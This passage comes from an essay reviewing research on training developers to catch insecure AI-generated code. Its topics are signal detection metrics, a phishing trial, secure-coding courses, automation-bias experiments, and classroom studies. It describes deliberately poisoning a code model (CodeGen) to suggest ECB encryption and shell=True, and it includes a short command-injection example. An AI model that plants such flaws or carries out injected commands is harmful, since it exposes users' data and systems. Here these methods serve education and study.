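| After course B | 20 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A company that counted only the flaws caught would rate the courses equal, since both raised the number from 8 to 20. But the graduates of course B reject half of the flawed suggestions and half of the secure ones, which is no better than chance. The course made them more suspicious, and they lost the little ability they had to tell flawed suggestions from secure ones. If they had kept their old d' of 0.44 and only lowered their threshold for rejecting, they would have caught 20 flaws while rejecting about 20 secure suggestions, rather than 30. Course A also made people readier to reject suggestions, as the fall in c shows, but they became much better at choosing which ones to reject.

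More suspicion can still be useful. If a missed flaw exposes customer accounts and a needless rejection takes five minutes, an employer may prefer engineers who lean towards rejection (a negative c). But a stern memo could probably achieve that, so the employer shouldn't pay for a course to do it.

Other fields already evaluate training this way. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts practised telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. Their d' rose by 0.36, while c shifted only slightly and the change was not statistically significant. This matches the pattern of course A.

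Researchers disagree about whether training people to spot false news improves their judgement or just makes them more sceptical of all news. Some analyses of games that teach players to spot manipulation found that players called more items false, including true ones. Van der Linden (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found better discrimination without a general rise in scepticism. Telling these outcomes apart requires measuring belief in true items as well as false ones. In *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation*, adding feedback to such games helped mainly because players became better at recognising real news. Engineers may similarly need practice on sound code, and a test containing only flawed code can't show whether that practice helped.

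If an engineer sees only four flawed suggestions and rejects them all, the hit rate H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. A common remedy, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of flawed suggestions, which turns four out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9. Engineers also edit suggestions as often as they accept or reject them, so the researchers must decide in advance how to count edits. For example, they could count an edit as a rejection only if it removes the flaw.

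Even a good d' doesn't show why someone accepted a bad suggestion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme that records each person's own decision before they see the AI's advice. Overreliance then means that a person had the right answer and gave it up for the AI's wrong one, which distinguishes it from ignorance. But asking engineers to commit to an answer first is itself a cognitive forcing function, so the measurement may reduce the overreliance it is meant to record.

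### A large trial of phishing training

The trial of phishing training that Ho and colleagues published in 2025 is a good model for testing workplace training. Between January and October 2023, UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly rounds. Each employee was randomly assigned to one of five groups and stayed in it throughout. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, in a general version or one based on the email they had just received. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error page.

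The trained groups' failure rate averaged 1.7 percentage points below the control group's. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between emails, training cut the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The effect was real but small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. Without a control group, a security team that sent the vacation message in January and the password message in June could wrongly credit training for the drop in clicks.

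The trial also shows why an evaluation should count everyone assigned to training. Employees who had completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who had received one and not finished it. But people who finish an optional exercise may have been more careful from the start. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who completed the static pages showed no such benefit, but they leave the question open. Employees completed only 24% of all training sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. The 1.7-point difference rightly includes the people who didn't finish, because an employer that buys the training will also have employees who don't finish it.

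In the trial, the hospital recorded clicks on fake emails but not how often staff ignored or reported genuine ones. Without that data, nobody can calculate d' or tell whether the training made staff better at distinguishing fake emails from genuine ones or just more suspicious of all emails.

The size of the effect may be different for developers. Clicking a link takes a second and needs no expertise, whereas judging an access check takes technical knowledge that a course can supply. The hospital's training was a web page that people could close at once, while a course for engineers may run for days. Phishing emails are also written to deceive, and an assistant's flaws usually aren't. These differences could make training for developers more effective, but repairing a suspicious function is far more work than rejecting a suspicious email. Busy developers will probably also skip whatever they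 can, and the difficulty of the test items can probably still outweigh the effect of the training.

### Comparing human and AI-written code

Some employers would rather ask whether AI-written code is less secure than what their engineers write by hand, but fair comparisons are hard to make. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, point out that earlier studies often gave people and models different tasks. One study took human-written functions from existing code and asked models to recreate each one from its opening line and short description, though the original programmer may have worked from different information. Another gave people and models the same instructions, but a single person wrote all the human code.

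Egli and Balebako propose giving people and models the same instructions, running their code in the same environment, and applying the same measures. But the same wording doesn't always convey the same task. A person reading a programming exercise understands that it calls for a program, while some of the models they tested just replied with the answer.

The data shrank quickly in the researchers' trial run. Five OpenAI models were to attempt 13 Python exercises 60 times each, for a total of 3,900 programs. The researchers could run 3,832 of them, and 2,615 gave the correct output. Only those 2,615 were checked for security, and the check flagged too few problems to support a conclusion. The human-written programs all worked, but many came from high-ranking entrants in a public programming contest, so they are weak evidence about ordinary developers.

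Correctness varied more with the exercise than with the model, though with 13 exercises and five models, the exercises had more room to differ. Security warnings were also concentrated in certain exercises. A study with two or three tasks could therefore favour humans or machines depending on which tasks it included.

In a study of training, checking only working code would also hide part of the cost if trained engineers finished fewer programs.

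### A trial for developers who use AI tools

A trial of training can avoid much of this difficulty because it doesn't need to compare people with machines. Every participant would use the same assistant, running the same model version, and only the training would differ. The participants should be working engineers, whereas 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

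The researchers would randomise whole teams, because colleagues review each other's code and a trained engineer would pass habits on to an untrained one. Some teams would take the security course, some would spend the same number of hours on an unrelated subject, such as making AI-written code run faster, and the rest would get only an occasional reminder that AI code can be insecure. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which phishing training worked no better than emails warning of the consequences of failing again, so a course for engineers should also have to work better than a reminder.

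For the main test, engineers would build ordinary features in a private copy of a real codebase, so that deliberately planted flaws couldn't reach customers. The instructions would not mention security. Some of the assistant's suggestions would contain these flaws, and others would be comparable but secure. Researchers could then calculate both d', which measures how well engineers distinguish flawed suggestions from secure ones, and c, which measures their general tendency to accept or reject suggestions. The flaws should include kinds the course didn't cover. Researchers would also check saved prompts to see whether engineers had started to state security requirements, and would tell participants the full purpose of the test afterwards.

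Engineers would take the test before the course, and again one month and six months after it. The researchers would rotate the sets of tasks between teams so that an easy set isn't mistaken for learning. They would tell engineers to look for vulnerabilities only at the end, to find out how many of the remaining misses came from inattention. Security specialists who don't know which teams took the course would also audit samples of the code the teams ship. The results should cover everyone assigned to each group, including people who skipped sessions, and report the time spent and the features finished.

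Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose untrained engineers reject 20% of flawed suggestions and each engineer in the trial judges one. By the standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 30% would require about 390 engineers per group. Teammates tend to behave alike, so with teams of six and a modest correlation of 0.1 between members, the number rises to nearly 600. Showing each engineer several flawed suggestions would reduce it, though probably not to the 44 developers in Mousavi's experiment.

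## Secure-coding courses and what they leave untaught

Secure-coding courses are older than AI coding assistants, and their designers assumed that developers would write the code themselves. A typical course covers the common classes of vulnerability one at a time. For each one, the instructor shows how an attack works, points to the line that allows it, and replaces that line with a safe one.

Many courses draw on the OWASP Top 10, a list of web application risks from the non-profit Open Web Application Security Project. The 2017 edition, current during most of the research described here, ranked injection first, broken access control fifth and cross-site scripting seventh. OWASP also offers a general secure-coding checklist. Šmarjov (2020) counts 202 items in it, from password management to memory handling, in *OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training*, a master's thesis at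 Tallinn University of Technology. Industry standards push companies to use material like this but don't specify which. Gasiba and Lechner (2019) quote one in *Raising Secure Coding Awareness for Software Developers in the Industry* that requires guidelines for every programming language a company uses but doesn't name any guidelines.

Secure-coding courses usually include short exercises. In a capture-the-flag exercise, teams score points by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or by repairing it. Gasiba and Lechner favour the defensive version for developers, partly because participants enjoy such games and earlier research linked happy developers with better code. Neither reason shows that players write safer code afterwards. *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments* (2021) lists survey questions for participants in one industrial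 programme, such as whether they felt prepared to handle secure-coding issues at work. The answers measure confidence rather than code security, and confidence was a poor predictor of code security in several of the experiments with AI assistants.

### Who gets any training

In *Training Developers to Code Securely*, the largest survey on the subject, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024) analysed 962 responses from people who code frequently. Just over half (495, or 51.5%) said no one had offered them training relevant to software security or privacy, 381 (39.6%) said someone had, and 86 said the question did not apply. The 39.6% overstates how many had been offered secure-coding training. When asked to describe the training, 40 people described ordinary IT security, such as avoiding phishing emails, 27 described privacy training only, and only 220 described something that taught secure coding.

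The courses varied widely in quality. Secure Code Warrior, a commercial platform, shows learners insecure code and offers several possible fixes. One respondent called it "mostly a waste of time" because its topics didn't apply to the team, but six others mentioned it favourably. Developers spoke more highly of training that was relevant to their work (a correlation of about 0.5). At least five people had been offered a course but didn't or couldn't attend, one because of project pressures.

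The same researchers returned to the survey in *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2026). They report that only 36 respondents, 3.74% of the sample, described training that was both relevant and at least monthly. The true number is probably higher, because 133 of the 220 descriptions gave no frequency. The survey reached developers mainly through posts by popular programming experts. It closed in January 2022, before AI assistants were in general use, so it can't show how many engineers have taken a course since then, let alone one that covers AI-written code.

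### From knowing about a flaw to catching it

The case for a course depends on two assumptions, that a developer who learns about a class of vulnerability will recognise it in code, and that a developer who recognises it will keep it out of the product. An earlier survey suggests that the first assumption is weak. In *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?*, Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues (2021) report asking 194 industry developers in 2020 about three high-impact weaknesses in each person's main programming language. Developers said they knew about the weakness in 71% of the answers. Counting "unsure" as a no, they said they could recognise code that contained it in only 49%, and write code without it in 50%.

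Those figures are self-ratings, and some are hard to believe. Of the 37 Python developers, 20 said they could recognise code with faulty permissions or access control, yet only 12 said they knew about that weakness. Gasiba and colleagues suspect that developers overestimate themselves, because security incidents keep increasing. That is weak evidence, since the amount of software is increasing too. But the size of the problem is roughly consistent with the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, in which 60 of 146 developers missed a vulnerability even after a warning. The researchers also concluded that developers struggle to recognise a flaw without a concrete attack scenario.

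Practice helps more with some flaws than with others. In an experiment in *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024), developers wrote ten short functions, used a tool to secure five code samples, and then attempted the original ten again without the tool. They improved more on checking input, where the repair is clear and repetitive, than on integer overflow or on errors in which a program uses memory it has already released. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the same functions twice, so the difference between flaws is more informative than the overall improvement. It suggests that practice would help less with access control, where no standard fix can repair every faulty rule because the right rule depends on who owns the record.

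AI assistants make it even harder for developers to apply what a secure-coding course taught them. Developers no longer type the database query themselves, so they have to remember the lesson on injection either when they write the request or when they review the code. The engineers Bappy and colleagues observed expected to deal with security during review.

The standard secure-coding course doesn't prepare developers well to use its lessons when they request code from an AI tool or review the result. To use a lesson in a request, the developer must turn knowledge of an attack into a requirement, such as "take the user's identity from the session and ignore any account number in the request". Courses that teach only the attack and the repaired line leave out this step. Andročec draws the lesson from Perry's experiment that if the human doesn't supply the requirement, the generator's default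 ships. To use a lesson in review, the developer must recognise the flaw in unfamiliar code, and in half of the answers in Gasiba's study, respondents said they couldn't. Developers also get a hint in course exercises that they don't get at work, since everyone in a security lab knows that the code contains a security flaw.

### What happened to the code

Even before AI assistants, researchers knew little about whether secure-coding courses made code safer. Ryan and colleagues looked for studies that mainly examined the effect of this training on code and found none. They did find studies that touched on it, but the evidence in those is muddled. For example, a laboratory study by Oliveira and colleagues reports that security classes and secure results were "highly correlated", but its table gives a correlation of −0.313, which would mean that people who had taken classes did slightly worse.

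A programming contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It left open whether security training prevents vulnerabilities. Teams wrote software and then attacked each other's, and some participants had taken a related online security course. The original 2016 paper reported a large but not statistically significant advantage for those participants (p = 0.086). Two later papers on the contest reported no significant effect, and one added that training probably has a small impact at most. A literature review then cited that paper as evidence that training doesn't prevent vulnerabilities. Ryan and colleagues rightly object that a result that narrowly misses significance is not evidence of no effect. Participants who hadn't taken the online course may also have learned secure coding elsewhere, which would shrink the difference.

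Field studies are scarce. Votipka and colleagues ran a capture-the-flag competition for developers at Dropbox and compared measurements taken before the event and six weeks after it. According to Šmarjov, participants began to look at their own work as an attacker would, became less confident that it was secure, and contacted the security team more often. Their code was also flagged less often as potentially vulnerable. Ryan, summarising the same study, mentions the changes in attitude but not the drop in flagged code, so that result needs caution. Developers who enter a hacking competition may also care more about security than their colleagues do. Poller and colleagues followed a one-off consultancy and training event and saw its momentum fade because nothing in the organisation kept it going.

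### The Tallinn thesis

Šmarjov had a record of vulnerabilities found by outsiders, which most researchers lack. The thesis examines a technology company with about 300 software engineers that pays independent hackers for reports through a private programme on HackerOne. The company introduced an on-site course in 2017, in which teams defended a small network against attacks, and the OWASP checklist in 2018. Šmarjov matched the reports to 78 web development projects and compared those with and without each measure.

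| Projects | Number | With at least one reported vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist completed | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| Checklist not completed | 33 | 15 (45%) |
| Project lead had taken the course | 50 | 12 (24%) |
| Project lead had not taken the course | 28 | 13 (46%) |

The odds of a report were 2.92 times higher without the checklist (p = 0.030) and 2.74 times higher without a trained lead (p = 0.042). Šmarjov describes the first figure as a likelihood 2.92 times higher, but the share of projects with a vulnerability was only twice as high without the checklist. Among the 25 projects with at least one report, the checklist was associated with less severe flaws and lower payouts to hackers, while the course made no significant difference to either. In the abstract, Šmarjov therefore says training affected only the "distribution" of vulnerabilities, meaning whether a project had any.

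This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but it can't establish that the course worked. Nobody assigned leads to the course at random, and engineers volunteered for projects. Teams that fill in a 202-item checklist are probably careful in other ways, and the thesis did not verify the completed checklists. Hackers had also had less time to find flaws in later projects, and by then more leads had had the chance to take the course. Neither p-value would remain significant after the usual correction for running both tests.

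A further analysis combined the checklist with whole-team training. Each additional trained developer was associated with 0.58 more vulnerabilities, while an increase in the trained share of the team from none to all was associated with 2.62 fewer. Taken literally, these figures oddly imply that training a whole team of four would remove about 0.3 vulnerabilities (4 × 0.58 − 2.62), while training a whole team of five would add about 0.3. Šmarjov suggests that larger teams write more code and so make more mistakes. That is plausible, and it means the number of trained developers partly reflects team size. The thesis's conclusion that the two measures work better together relies on this model, so I would not put much weight on it.

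The course didn't cover access control, an omission that Šmarjov doesn't discuss but that may be the most useful finding for someone designing a course. Between 2015 and 2019, broken access control accounted for 193 of the company's 522 valid reports, more than any other category, while injection accounted for eight. The course did cover SQL injection, cross-site scripting, path traversal (in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder), and the configuration of servers, encrypted connections and cookies. An engineer could have done well on every exercise and still approved the profile endpoint that trusts the request body.

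### Why vendors' figures are weak evidence

Companies that sell courses report much larger effects. Writing for Secure Code Warrior, Madou (2024) reports in *Trust Score Reveals the Value of Secure-by-Design Upskilling Initiatives* that training reduced customers' vulnerabilities by 22% to 84%, and that firms with 7,000 or more developers can expect a 47% to 53% reduction.

The figures come from 26% of the vendor's customers, and the article doesn't explain how those customers were chosen. If the customers with good results were the ones willing to share their data, the average would look excellent even if training did nothing for the rest. The article also doesn't define a vulnerability, say who counted them, give the period, or compare the results with those of untrained teams. A firm that buys a course may well be fixing old flaws and buying a scanner at the same time. It is also more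 likely to buy a course after an unusually bad year, when some improvement would probably have come anyway.

Madou presents the consistency among large firms as reassuring, but large firms could get similar results because they all made the same changes besides training. The wider spread among small firms is what chance produces when the numbers are small. Madou also describes a "correlation" in one sentence, then says in the next that training "resulted in" reductions.

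The claim may still be true. Secure Code Warrior says it holds data on more than 250,000 learners at over 600 organisations, and it could run a much better study than a master's student can. If a large customer trained half its teams six months before the other half, with the same scanner and release rules for both, the difference between the halves would be useful evidence. Until a vendor publishes such a study, a buyer should treat the percentages as advertising. The same applies to the courses on AI-written code that vendors now sell.

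### Knowledge is necessary but not enough

The people who catch flaws in AI-written code have security knowledge, so it is tempting to conclude that engineers need more of it. But most people who have it don't use it unless somebody asks, which also makes it tempting to conclude that more of it won't help.

The first is nearly right. Of the two engineers in the SOUPS study who caught a flaw, one recognised it on sight. The other mainly needed to think of asking the agent, but he still had to understand the answer and judge whether it mattered. Knowledge can come from the tool, a colleague or a test, but an engineer who is the last check needs to have some of it already.

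Šmarjov describes an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues in which 30 developers reviewed a web application for vulnerabilities. Developers with more years of experience were, if anything, less accurate, while those who had done more web security reviews found more flaws. People who enjoy finding flaws may do more reviews, so this doesn't prove that reviewing improved their skill. The experiment still suggests that a long career or a certificate is a poor substitute for practice at security review.

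The best evidence for the second conclusion comes from experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues on password storage, which Ryan and colleagues summarise in their 2026 article. Explicitly asking developers to code securely raised the odds of secure storage by up to 30 times. A 30-fold rise in odds means a smaller rise in probability, but still a very large one, for example from 5% of developers to about 61%. Freelancers who believed they were writing production software were still more than three times as likely to submit a secure solution when asked. A course on password hashing would not have helped developers who already knew how to do it but did so only when someone mentioned security.

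But asking people for secure code only gets them to apply what they already know. Mousavi's developers knew that security would count, and none of them added the PKCE safeguard. Coursework did not protect students from flawed AI code either, in the Bifröst experiment described in the next section. So I don't think the two views really compete. An engineer has to think of checking and then recognise what is wrong, and weakness at either step limits the benefit of improving the other.

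Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers think to check an access rule 20% of the time and recognise a faulty one half the time when they do check. They would catch 10% of the flaws. A good conventional course that raised recognition to 80% would bring the total to only 16%. Getting engineers into the habit of checking 60% of the time, without teaching them anything new about flaws, would bring it to 30%. The course and the habit together would bring it to 48%. With the course alone, engineers would rarely use what they learned because they would still rarely check, so a company that measured only the course might wrongly conclude that training hardly works.

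### What a course must add for AI-assisted work

The most obvious gap is practice in writing security requirements. After a lesson on access control, learners could write the requirement they would give an AI assistant, and a partner could try to write a test from it. The partner could write a test for "Only the logged-in owner may change the email address", but not for "Make the endpoint secure", because it is unclear what to test. The instructor could also see who has understood the rule and who has only memorised a line of Python.

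Learners also need to look for missing protections. Conventional labs favour flaws that sit on a particular line, because an instructor can point at them. In many of the failures in the 2026 experiments, the code left something out, such as PKCE, a check of the server name or protection against cross-site request forgery. An engineer can read every line of such code, find each one reasonable, and still miss the problem. Each lesson should therefore cover the protections a feature needs as well as what a bad version looks like.

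A company should choose course topics based on the mistakes that reach its reviewers. Ryan's 2024 paper quotes a security auditor whose team periodically checks which kinds of vulnerability developers are producing and gives them a very small amount of training "just on those things". For AI-assisted teams, the company's record of mistakes should include insecure suggestions that somebody caught before release, and it will need updating whenever the company changes models. The Tallinn company could have seen from its own reports that access control should take up the first hour of the course.

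Secure-coding courses cannot replace support from managers. In the 2026 article, Ryan and colleagues write that developers must be equipped to detect insecure code from AI tools, but they put at least as much weight on employers saying that security is a priority and allowing time for it. Among respondents whose workplaces had all 12 of the security practices in the survey, 91% said their team gave security high priority, yet 59% spent about two hours a week or less on it. Some of those teams may have made security so routine that they don't count the hours. In others, an engineer will return from a course with more to check but the same deadline. A written security requirement in each work ticket would at least ensure that someone had asked for the security work.

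## Practice with deliberately flawed AI code

Some instructors let learners find out for themselves that AI-written code can be insecure. They set up an AI tool to fail, let the learner accept a flawed answer, and then explain what was wrong with it. If the method works, the learner trusts the tool less on similar tasks and checks its output more closely. Everyday use seldom teaches this, because insecure code usually runs and the developer may never hear about the flaw. In the exercise, the instructor knows where the flaw is and can point it out.

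The method comes from experiments on people who supervised simulated aircraft and spacecraft. Those experiments are older and better controlled than any on programmers, and their results are mixed on which errors practice can reduce.

### Explaining automation bias to operators

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that used explanation alone. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on tasks modelled on flying an airliner. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched a map and some gauges, and pressed a button when certain events occurred. An automated aid announced most events and told them what to press. Over four simulated flights, it failed to announce six events, each a chance for an omission error, and gave six wrong instructions, each a chance for a commission error. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always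 right, so they could have caught all its mistakes.

One group of students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another learned that they had to. The last group also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, students who heard the explanation followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told to check and 3.84 for those told only that they could. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and the training made no difference to them. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" next to each instruction reduced either kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

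A short lesson on automation bias had some effect, though the students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Skitka doesn't report how each group responded to correct instructions, so the lesson may simply have made students ignore the aid more often. The lesson may have failed to reduce omission errors because nothing reminds a student to check when the aid misses an event.

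Lowering people's trust in an aid may not protect them. In another experiment in the same report, students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid.

### Letting operators see the automation fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing a failure trains people better than hearing about one. In the study, 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. Half of them then practised with an aid that caught all ten practice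 faults. For the other half, the aid missed two of the ten, and the experimenter gave feedback after each practice run to make sure the students had noticed.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned that the aid could miss faults, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen it miss faults in practice. When the aid later missed another fault, the rates were 22% and 18%. By then the students who had only been warned had also seen a miss and had apparently learned the same lesson from it, but the trained students had learned it in practice, where a miss could do no harm.

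Commission errors did not fall. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students acted on it, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became careful only about the kind of failure they had met.

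A larger experiment confirms that people can learn to resist wrong advice by experiencing it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students a similar task and warning. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. After five to 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave all the students a final wrong one. Of the students who had seen the early mistake, 4.5% accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others.

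| Experiment | Training or experience | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Explanation of both errors | 2.59 of 6, against 3.84 | No difference |
| Bahner and colleagues | Faults the aid missed | No difference | 18% at the first miss, against 80% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | A wrong diagnosis | 4.5%, against 20.4% | Not measured |

Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic, writing in the abstract of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Some trained people still erred in every one of these experiments, so the claim is true if "prevented" means eliminated, but it is too strong if it means that training has no effect.

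People can also miss errors when they check for them. Eleven of Reichenbach's students accepted the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading needed to disprove it. Reichenbach and colleagues questioned them immediately afterwards and concluded that most of the five had looked at the readings without taking them in. An engineer can presumably scroll through a whole code change without taking it in, then approve it.

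These results suggest that one kind of exercise won't be enough for programmers. An engineer who has seen an assistant propose bad encryption may read its next proposal more critically, but still believe the assistant when it reviews code and reports no problems. To cover both errors, a course would need flawed suggestions and flawed code that an AI reviewer has passed as clean. In Reichenbach's simulation, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so people learned of the failure within about a minute. An insecure program gives no such signal, so the exercise has to show engineers when they have missed a flaw.

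### How Bifröst works

Bifröst, a classroom system, supplies this signal for AI-written code. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Aware but Unprepared*, used it with undergraduates in a security class. They asked 68 students how much they trusted AI-written code to work and to be secure, then excluded seven who had never used AI programming tools.

The researchers poisoned CodeGen 6.1B, an open model for writing code, so that every student would encounter the same flaws. They trained it further on examples of insecure answers to two particular tasks. They also built a plugin for Visual Studio Code, the editor that 64 of the 68 students already used. Students typed a description of the code they wanted and could press a button to insert the model's answer. They could also change the answer, reject it or write their own code. Nobody told them that the model was poisoned. The server recorded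 each answer and what the student did with it.

In one task, students wrote functions to encrypt and decrypt data with AES, a standard algorithm that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. The poisoned model suggested ECB mode, which encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of data produce identical encrypted blocks. If a company encrypted its salary records this way, with one salary to a block, anyone who saw the encrypted table could tell which employees earned the same. CBC mode avoids this problem by mixing each block with the previous encrypted one and starting from an unpredictable value. GCM mode also hides repetition, and it detects tampering.

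The other task was to write a Python function that runs Linux commands, and here the model suggested the setting `shell=True`. These two lines, which are an illustration and not the students' code, show what the setting does:

```python
subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)

subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", host])
```

Both lines check whether another computer responds. The first passes the whole string to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell treats a semicolon as a break between commands. If a website visitor can set `host` and enters `example.com; cat passwords.txt`, the server checks the site and then prints the password file. The second line passes the visitor's text to `ping` as a single value, so `ping` treats all of it as the name of a computer to look for.

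The flawed answers to both tasks ran without errors, and the task descriptions never mentioned security. After students submitted their code, the researchers scanned it with two static-analysis tools, Bandit and CodeQL. They then emailed each student a personal report that identified the vulnerable lines and explained what caused the problem. The report also disclosed that the model had been poisoned on purpose and ended with a link to an optional survey, which repeated the earlier question about trust in the security of AI code.

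### What the students submitted

Of the 61 students, 58 submitted the ECB flaw and 60 submitted `shell=True`. Neither security coursework nor scepticism gave much protection. Fifty-one of the students had already finished a security course, and of the 31 who had said before the tasks that they distrusted the security of AI code, 28 still submitted the ECB flaw.

The server logs show how the three exceptions avoided ECB. Two had asked for a secure mode, CBC or GCM, in their prompts. The third was the only one of the 61 students to correct a flawed answer. This student was offered ECB but submitted CBC, and later removed `shell=True` from the model's answer to the other task.

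The ECB result is stronger than the `shell=True` result. `shell=True` is dangerous only when an outsider can influence the command, and a function written to run any command it receives would be risky even without that setting. The scanners check for the setting, so some of the 60 programs they flagged may have been no worse than a careful programmer's version.

Park and colleagues' data can't establish their conclusion that the students had security knowledge but failed to apply it. The researchers didn't test whether the students knew what is wrong with ECB, and a student can pass a security course without remembering that. Asking the students to look again after a warning, as Braz and colleagues did in their experiment, would have shown which ones had only forgotten to check. The study also had no group working without the assistant, so nobody knows how many students would have chosen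 ECB from an online tutorial.

Park and colleagues call a critical attitude a crucial first step and point out that all three students who avoided the ECB flaw had expressed distrust. This is weak evidence that attitude made a difference, because about half the class had expressed distrust, and three students picked at random would all come from that half about one time in eight. The finding that 28 distrustful students accepted the flaw is much firmer.

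### What changed after the report

Of the 61 students, 21 completed a second survey that the researchers could match to their first. Among these 21, the number who distrusted the security of AI code rose from 10 (47.6%) to 15 (71.4%). The change was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.033), which counts only a shift towards distrust as evidence. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.066, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Park and colleagues say they chose the direction when they designed the study, which makes the one-sided test defensible.

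The students' reasons also changed. The number who gave no specific security reason for their answer fell from eight to three, and the number who mentioned vulnerabilities rose from seven to ten. The number who mentioned checking the code themselves rose only from two to four, which is a little discouraging because the exercise is meant to encourage checking.

None of this shows that Bifröst trains anybody. Students received the survey with a report telling them they had submitted vulnerable code from a sabotaged model, so it would have been odd for them to express more trust afterwards. The study had no control group that did the tasks without receiving a report, and no later task to test whether students had become less likely to accept insecure code. Park and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations and describe Bifröst as a framework for measurement and feedback. It is valuable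 for measurement because it showed that students accepted flaws they had good reason to look for.

A behavioural retest would also be hard to run fairly. Students who now know that the plugin was poisoned will be suspicious of it, but that is weak evidence of how they treat the assistant they use every day. The number who mentioned poisoning or the model's training data as a risk rose from one to four, so some may have concluded that attackers can corrupt a model rather than that ordinary models make mistakes. A fair retest would take place some weeks later, using an ordinary assistant and a flaw the report hadn't explained.

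### The Auckland study of planted bugs

A much larger study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), analysed the work of 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students wrote prompts for an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve tasks such as counting the negative numbers in a list. The assistant's code contained deliberately planted errors, and the instructions warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully.

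The platform ran each of the model's answers against hidden tests before the student saw it. If the answer failed, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the platform asked the same model to write five versions, each with a realistic bug, and showed the student the first version that compiled and failed the tests. Typical planted bugs included a counter that started at the wrong value, a loop that ran one step too far, and a reversed comparison. The interface didn't reveal whether a bug was planted or the model's own.

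When the first answer contained a planted bug, 68% of students began by editing the code, compared with 45% when the bug was the model's own. Of the students who edited, 92% fixed a planted bug without writing another prompt, and 63% fixed one of the model's own. The typical repair to a planted bug changed four characters. Pădurean and colleagues sensibly do not conclude that planted bugs teach better. They had inserted those bugs into working code, so there was less to repair, whereas the model's own failures often came from misunderstanding the task.

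The exercise got beginners to read and repair code they hadn't written, and many said it was good practice in debugging. The study had no comparison group and didn't test what students could do later, so it can't show that they learned more than they would have from other exercises.

The exercise also concerned functional bugs, which is a large difference for security. Students knew from the hidden tests that something was wrong, so they never had to decide whether to check. One student compared the exercise to chess puzzles. The comparison is good because someone solving a puzzle knows, unlike someone playing a game, that there is a winning move to find. An instructor could add a hidden test that logs in as one user and tries to edit another's profile, but students would then practise repairing an access rule without practising how to suspect that one is faulty.

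The proportion of bad answers was also unrealistic. Only about 7% of the assistant's replies contained correct code. The platform had planted a bug in 44% of them, and another 46% contained the model's own mistakes. A student who assumed that every answer was wrong would have done very well, but the same assumption would waste a good deal of time at work.

### Flaws in the learner's own project

Textbook examples of vulnerabilities tend to be short and artificial, and students may not connect them with code they would write. *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (Frazier and Damevski, 2026) describes InjectEd, a system that uses a language model to plant a vulnerability in a program the student has already written. InjectEd takes the type of flaw from a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, edits the student's code to include it,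 and checks that the program still works.

Seventy-one students in a software engineering course and a database course tried the system. For each project, it planted three types of flaw, chosen at random from the instructor's list, in each of the two largest files. The instructor then picked the most instructive of the six results. Half the students, chosen at random, saw their own altered code, and the others saw a textbook example of the same weakness. All of them then rated the experience on 12 five-point scales.

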